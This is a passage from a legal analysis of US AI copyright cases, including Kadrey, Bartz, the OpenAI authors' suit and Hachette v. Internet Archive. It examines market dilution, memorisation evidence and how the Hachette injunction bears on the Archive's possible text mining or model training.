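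The authors have offered more evidence of dilution than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did. They assert that OpenAI's models can generate competitive books in minutes, and they give a figure for the share of new books that contain AI-generated content, which is blacked out in the public version. This evidence bears mainly on the first two of Chhabria's five steps. OpenAI replies that the authors know of no sale they lost to a book written with its models, and that they have produced no empirical analysis of their own.

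OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, used actual sales data, which makes his work harder to dismiss than the ranking studies. He found no systematic fall in sales of the authors' books after OpenAI launched its products. He also found no statistically significant difference in sales trends between more than 100 of these books and a control group that OpenAI had not used for training. But the control group is a poor test of dilution, because large numbers of AI-generated thrillers would hurt sales of every thriller, whether or not OpenAI had trained on it, so both groups could lose sales together. The authors are also mostly famous, and Chhabria expected famous authors to suffer least, so the results are weak evidence about lesser-known writers.

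### How much of a book comes back out

If a chatbot gave users most of a book on request, a court would need only one inference to find harm, as in the lending case. In the New York lawsuit, which covers seven OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, experts for both sides have tested how close the models come to doing this. The available figures come from OpenAI's brief.

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million sampled ChatGPT conversations for verbatim or nearly verbatim text from the authors' books and found it in about 14 of them (0.00007%). The authors' expert used a different method on a partly overlapping sample and found it in 0.00003% of conversations. In the news publishers' cases, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

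These searches measure what ordinary users receive. The authors' expert tested what the models can reproduce by sending them more than 5.3 million prompts designed to extract text from the books. He used OpenAI's interface for software developers, and OpenAI says his techniques do not work in ChatGPT. About 0.53% of the attempts, or roughly 28,000, produced text from the books. Only three passages were longer than 300 consecutive words, all from a book by George R. R. Martin. The longest was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel, and Amazon's free sample contains the same passage.

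A continuous passage of 1,899 words is far longer than the 50 words and punctuation marks in *Kadrey*, so Chhabria's finding about Llama doesn't automatically apply to other models. It is also far shorter than the whole books that the Archive lent. In *Google Books*, the plaintiffs pieced together snippets amounting to 16% of a book and still lost, but those snippets were scattered, and the judges said that a coherent block of the same size would raise a very different question. The 1,899-word passage is easier to read than scattered snippets, but it hardly replaces a novel of more than 300,000 words.

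### Rulings still to come

Others have also tried to persuade Stein. In a brief of 1 September, the United States (2026) warned him that a mistaken view of fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents creators, argued in October that markets for training licences already exist and that harm to them should count. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright litigation, reported in *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* that the last briefs were due on 6 November. Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of 5 November, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

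In June 2026 the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey* asked Chhabria for permission to appeal before the end of the case, which could have brought it before an appeals court in California sooner. They wanted to appeal the question of whether downloading books from a shadow library can be fair use because the company later trains a model on them. The authors cited Alsup's remark that such piracy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing". Meta replied in its *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Certify Partial Summary Judgment Order* (2026) that Alsup had expressly declined to decide *Bartz* on that rule.

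The two sides also disagreed about a May 2025 report on AI training by the US Copyright Office. The authors cited it in support, but Meta pointed out that the Office said only that knowing use of pirated data should weigh against fair use "without being determinative". The authors left dilution for a later appeal. Meta called it one of the "genuinely novel issues" in the case and suggested that the authors were avoiding it because they had no evidence.

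Chhabria had refused the request by 8 July. He called the issue difficult and conceded that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point". But he expected a final judgment soon in at least one of the cases against Meta in his court, which would let the Ninth Circuit consider the downloading together with the other questions about training. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026) reproduces the order. A hearing on the authors' remaining claim, that Meta distributed their books to others while downloading them, is set for 25 February 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026).

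Meta also faces two newer proposed class actions in New York, *Elsevier v. Meta* and *Hobbs v. Meta*, which raise many of the same claims as *Kadrey*. Meta has told the *Elsevier* court that it will ask to move that case to the Northern District of California. If it succeeds, the publishers will argue in a circuit where *Hachette* is persuasive but not binding.

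## What the ruling means for the Archive's own text mining

The Internet Archive has its own interest in how courts treat AI training. It scanned millions of books to lend them, and the scans could also be used for text mining, which means using computers to find patterns or facts in many texts. The publishers' lawsuit did not challenge that use.

The Archive already supports some text mining. According to the Internet Archive, one of its developers explained at an October 2023 event that software converts page images into text, which makes the books searchable and opens the collection to bulk research and text analysis. Its research service, ARCH, also gives scholars datasets drawn from archived websites, such as the text of the pages and the links between them. ARCH started with websites, so the legal questions about book scans concern both what the Archive does now and what it might do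 next.

### The Archive's statements on AI

The Archive took a position on AI training more than a year before the Hachette ruling. After a US Copyright Office session in the first half of 2023, the Internet Archive wrote that it was "both sensible and lawful" under US law "to let the robots read". One reason was that millions or even billions of people have written material on the open web, and no developer could find and negotiate with them all. This reason is less persuasive for commercially published books, which name their authors and publishers.

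In comments to the same office that autumn, the Internet Archive argued that existing law was adequate because fair use had dealt with earlier kinds of machine learning and text mining. It warned that new licensing markets could strengthen the largest technology and media companies. According to a reader who quoted the full filing in a comment on the announcement, the Archive agreed with the Library Copyright Alliance, a group of US library associations, that using data to train AI models "will generally be a fair use". *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook* traces the alliance's view to the Google Books and HathiTrust decisions.

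The Archive returned to the subject three times in the first half of 2025, after losing its appeal. It says it urged the British government to keep an exception for non-commercial text mining, but complained that the current version makes libraries rescan the same physical material for each project. In May its founder, Brewster Kahle, warned in the Archive's *Protect Fair Use, Especially Now* (2025) that "recent writings about generative AI" could undermine fair use and harm libraries. He did not name the writings, though the Copyright Office had published its report on AI training that month.

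In June, the Internet Archive's *A Win for Fair Use Is a Win for Libraries* (2025) welcomed Judge Alsup's decision in *Bartz*. It praised his approval of both the training and the scanning of purchased books, but left out his ruling against Anthropic's pirated library. The Archive objected only to the weight Alsup gave to the destruction of the paper books, because it feared that such a condition could harm libraries and archives.

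None of these three posts mentions the Hachette ruling. The omission is most noticeable in the June post, because Hachette and Alsup's ruling conflict on whether a format change is transformative. A reader asked about this conflict and suggested a post to explain it, but no reply appears below the question. Alsup went further than the Archive had asked the Second Circuit to go, since the Archive had defended its scanning only as a means to lending. The Archive seems to hold the same view on AI as it did before Hachette, that fair use already covers training and new restrictions would hurt libraries.

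The Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose lawyers helped represent the Archive in the appeal, has made the legal argument in more detail. In comments to the Copyright Office, EFF (2023) wrote that copyright does not protect much of what a model learns, such as the fact that limes are green or the formulas of familiar plots. In January 2026, EFF added that requiring permission for training could also threaten text mining in science and medicine. But a court could require permission for training and still allow text mining without it. Under the distinction Judge Chhabria drew in *Kadrey*, text mining that only counts or locates words belongs with a search index, because it does not depend on good writing.

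### What the injunction forbids

A permanent injunction also restricts what the Archive may do in future. The parties agreed on most of the wording, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction Subject to Reservation of Right of Appeal* (2023). The order protects books to which the four publishers hold exclusive rights, including books they had not yet published. A publisher must first notify the Archive of a title, usually by sending a catalogue, and the Archive has 14 days to comply.

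The parties left one dispute to Judge Koeltl: whether the order should protect books sold only in print. He limited the order to books that are also available for electronic licensing. The injunction does not cover print-only books or other publishers' books, although copyright still protects them.

The agreed injunction bars the Archive from publicly distributing, displaying or performing the publishers' books in digital form, and from copying them for that purpose. The Second Circuit summarised it more broadly, as barring the Archive from "distributing or reproducing" the books. The injunction does not require the Archive to delete its scans. A scan that the Archive keeps or makes only for computer analysis therefore seems to fall outside the order.

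The text also makes exceptions that let the Archive show short portions of a book where that is fair use, giving Google Books as an example, and serve readers with print disabilities. The Archive may also rely on the Copyright Act's exceptions for libraries, including section 108, which permits a small number of copies for purposes such as preservation.

However, the agreed text of the injunction states that conduct outside its prohibitions may still infringe and that the publishers waive no claims over it. If the Archive analysed its scans, the publishers would probably have to bring a new lawsuit instead of asking Koeltl to enforce the injunction. The Archive is based in San Francisco, but the publishers sued it in New York in 2020, and a second case there would start from the Hachette ruling.

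### Word counts and closed research

Publishing word counts is the least risky thing the Archive might do with its scans. The search engine decisions, which the Hachette ruling left in place, already allow a service to tell users how often a term appears in a book. A table showing how often a novel uses the word "moon" is no substitute for the novel. The Archive's non-commercial status would also help, although Google won without it.

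The Archive would have to limit its published counts to short word sequences. If it published every ten-word sequence in a book, a program could rebuild most of the text by matching the last nine words of one sequence with the first nine of the next.

The origin of the scans poses a less obvious difficulty, because Google scanned books to make them searchable, whereas the Archive scanned them to lend. A publisher could argue that copies made for an unlawful purpose should not become a research collection afterwards. The Hachette ruling does not address this, and the California decisions give no clear answer. Alsup considered each use separately but did not excuse Anthropic's pirated library. Chhabria looked at a copy's ultimate purpose, which for these scans was originally lending.

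The Archive could reply that its paper copies were bought or donated, not pirated, and that under *Warhol* courts should judge the specific use in dispute. It could also scan the stored books again, solely for analysis. That would weaken the objection but require the same duplicated work that the Archive complained about in Britain.

The Archive could also let researchers run programs on the full text in a closed system that returns only results. The main obstacle would be the Second Circuit's statement that a use does not become transformative simply because it can "facilitate research". But these researchers would not see the works themselves, as TVEyes's subscribers and the Archive's borrowers did.

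A footnote in the ruling supports this distinction. The judges said that even if letting writers link to sources were transformative, the Archive had opened entire books to millions of people, most of whom were not writing articles. A closed system would give researchers only what they need for their analysis. If they could also open the scans and read them, the system would start to resemble a lending library, and calling its readers researchers would do little to support the Archive's fair use defense.

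Scans matter for text mining because licences for electronic copies often prevent it. Authors Alliance explains that university libraries usually get electronic journals and ebooks under contracts that can take away researchers' fair use rights. More than forty countries reserve text mining rights for scientific research, and in the European Union a contract cannot override them. A US library that scans a printed book it owns is normally bound only by copyright, not by such a contract.

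### A model trained by a nonprofit

If the Archive trained a language model on its scans and released it for anyone to download, the best support for a fair use defense would come from a remark at the end of *Kadrey*. Judge Chhabria of the Northern District of California wrote that training a model "for nonprofit purposes, like national security or medical research" might be fair use despite some market dilution. Earlier in the order, he said that if copying harms the market, whether the copying was part of a for-profit or an academic project could matter a great deal.

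The Second Circuit's finding that the Archive's lending was non-commercial would help the Archive defend training a model. Meta gave Llama away, but Chhabria still treated its training as commercial because Meta expected to earn billions from generative AI. If the Archive charged nothing and earned nothing directly from its model, it would have a much better claim to be non-commercial than Meta had.

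But Chhabria's examples describe what a model is for as well as who trains it. A model for medical researchers would probably produce few competing novels. A general chatbot could produce as many as Llama, and authors would lose the same sales whoever trained it. The remark also does not bind a judge in New York, and the Hachette ruling shows that a non-commercial purpose may not be enough for fair use.

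The Copyright Office took a similar approach to Chhabria's in its May 2025 report. As the law firm Lowenstein Sandler summarises it, non-commercial research is more likely to be fair if it does not enable people to reproduce protected content. This condition would be harder to meet with a downloadable model. Anthropic could filter what Claude sent to users, but the Archive would have no control over a model running on someone else's computer. The Archive would have to prevent the model from memorising books, and test for memorisation before release. If the model could still produce long passages from a protected book, the publishers might also argue that releasing it violated the injunction.

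### Giving the files to an AI developer

Handing the full text of the scans to an AI company would be the hardest of these activities to defend, because the company would receive whole books. In its reply brief, the Internet Archive (2024) told the Second Circuit that its lending was different from "posting an ebook online for anyone to read or copy". The difference was its controls, which limited the number of borrowers and prevented them from copying the files. A developer would need files without those controls.

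The Archive could argue that supplying one company is not supplying the public, and that the company wants the files for training, not reading. The Second Circuit did measure the amount copied by what reached the public, but it also asked what would happen if everyone did the same. If every library supplied developers for free, developers would have little reason to buy or license books. Chhabria discounted such losses, but a New York judge might give them more weight, since the Second Circuit counted lost ebook licences as harm in Hachette. The Archive would also be relying on someone else's purpose, as TVEyes did when it pointed to its subscribers' research. And if the Archive charged for the files, it could lose the benefit of the finding that its use was non-commercial.

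The injunction adds a further risk because it forbids the Archive to contribute knowingly and materially to anyone else's infringing copying of the protected books. Copying that is fair use does not infringe, so this clause would not apply if the developer's training is fair use, but US courts have not settled that question. If a court later decides that the training was not fair use, the Archive could have violated the order by supplying the files.

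News publishers already worry about a similar problem with the Wayback Machine, the Archive's collection of old web pages. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that the New York Times began blocking the Archive in late 2025. It also mentions a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found the Archive's data in major AI training sets. In March 2026, EFF objected that the Archive is not "building commercial AI systems". That fairly defends the Archive's motives, but the publishers worry that other companies will take their articles from it.

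### Do AI companies get better treatment than libraries?

The reader who questioned the Archive's June post had noticed the apparent unfairness of letting a company worth billions scan books to build a commercial product while barring a nonprofit from lending its scans for free.

The difference arises mostly because Anthropic kept its scans to itself, while the Archive gave readers whole books. Alsup's order would not have protected Anthropic if the company had opened its library to the public. Anthropic also paid to settle the claims over its pirated books. The Hachette ruling does not stop the Archive from training a model, and libraries have some rights that AI companies lack, such as making preservation copies under section 108.

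Neither court preferred commercial uses. The Archive lost despite being a nonprofit, and Meta won, because both courts gave more weight to whether the copying had a new purpose than to whether the copier was a business.

The complaint is stronger for scanning alone. Alsup approved Anthropic's format change partly because the company destroyed each paper book. A company that wants only the text can easily do that, but for a library it may defeat the purpose of having the book. The Archive told the Second Circuit that libraries build permanent collections so that future generations can consult older editions, and a scan does not replace the physical object for everyone who studies books. If other courts adopt Alsup's reasoning and treat destruction as essential, a company could scan almost any book it buys and keep the scan after destroying the paper, while a library that kept both would need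 another defence.
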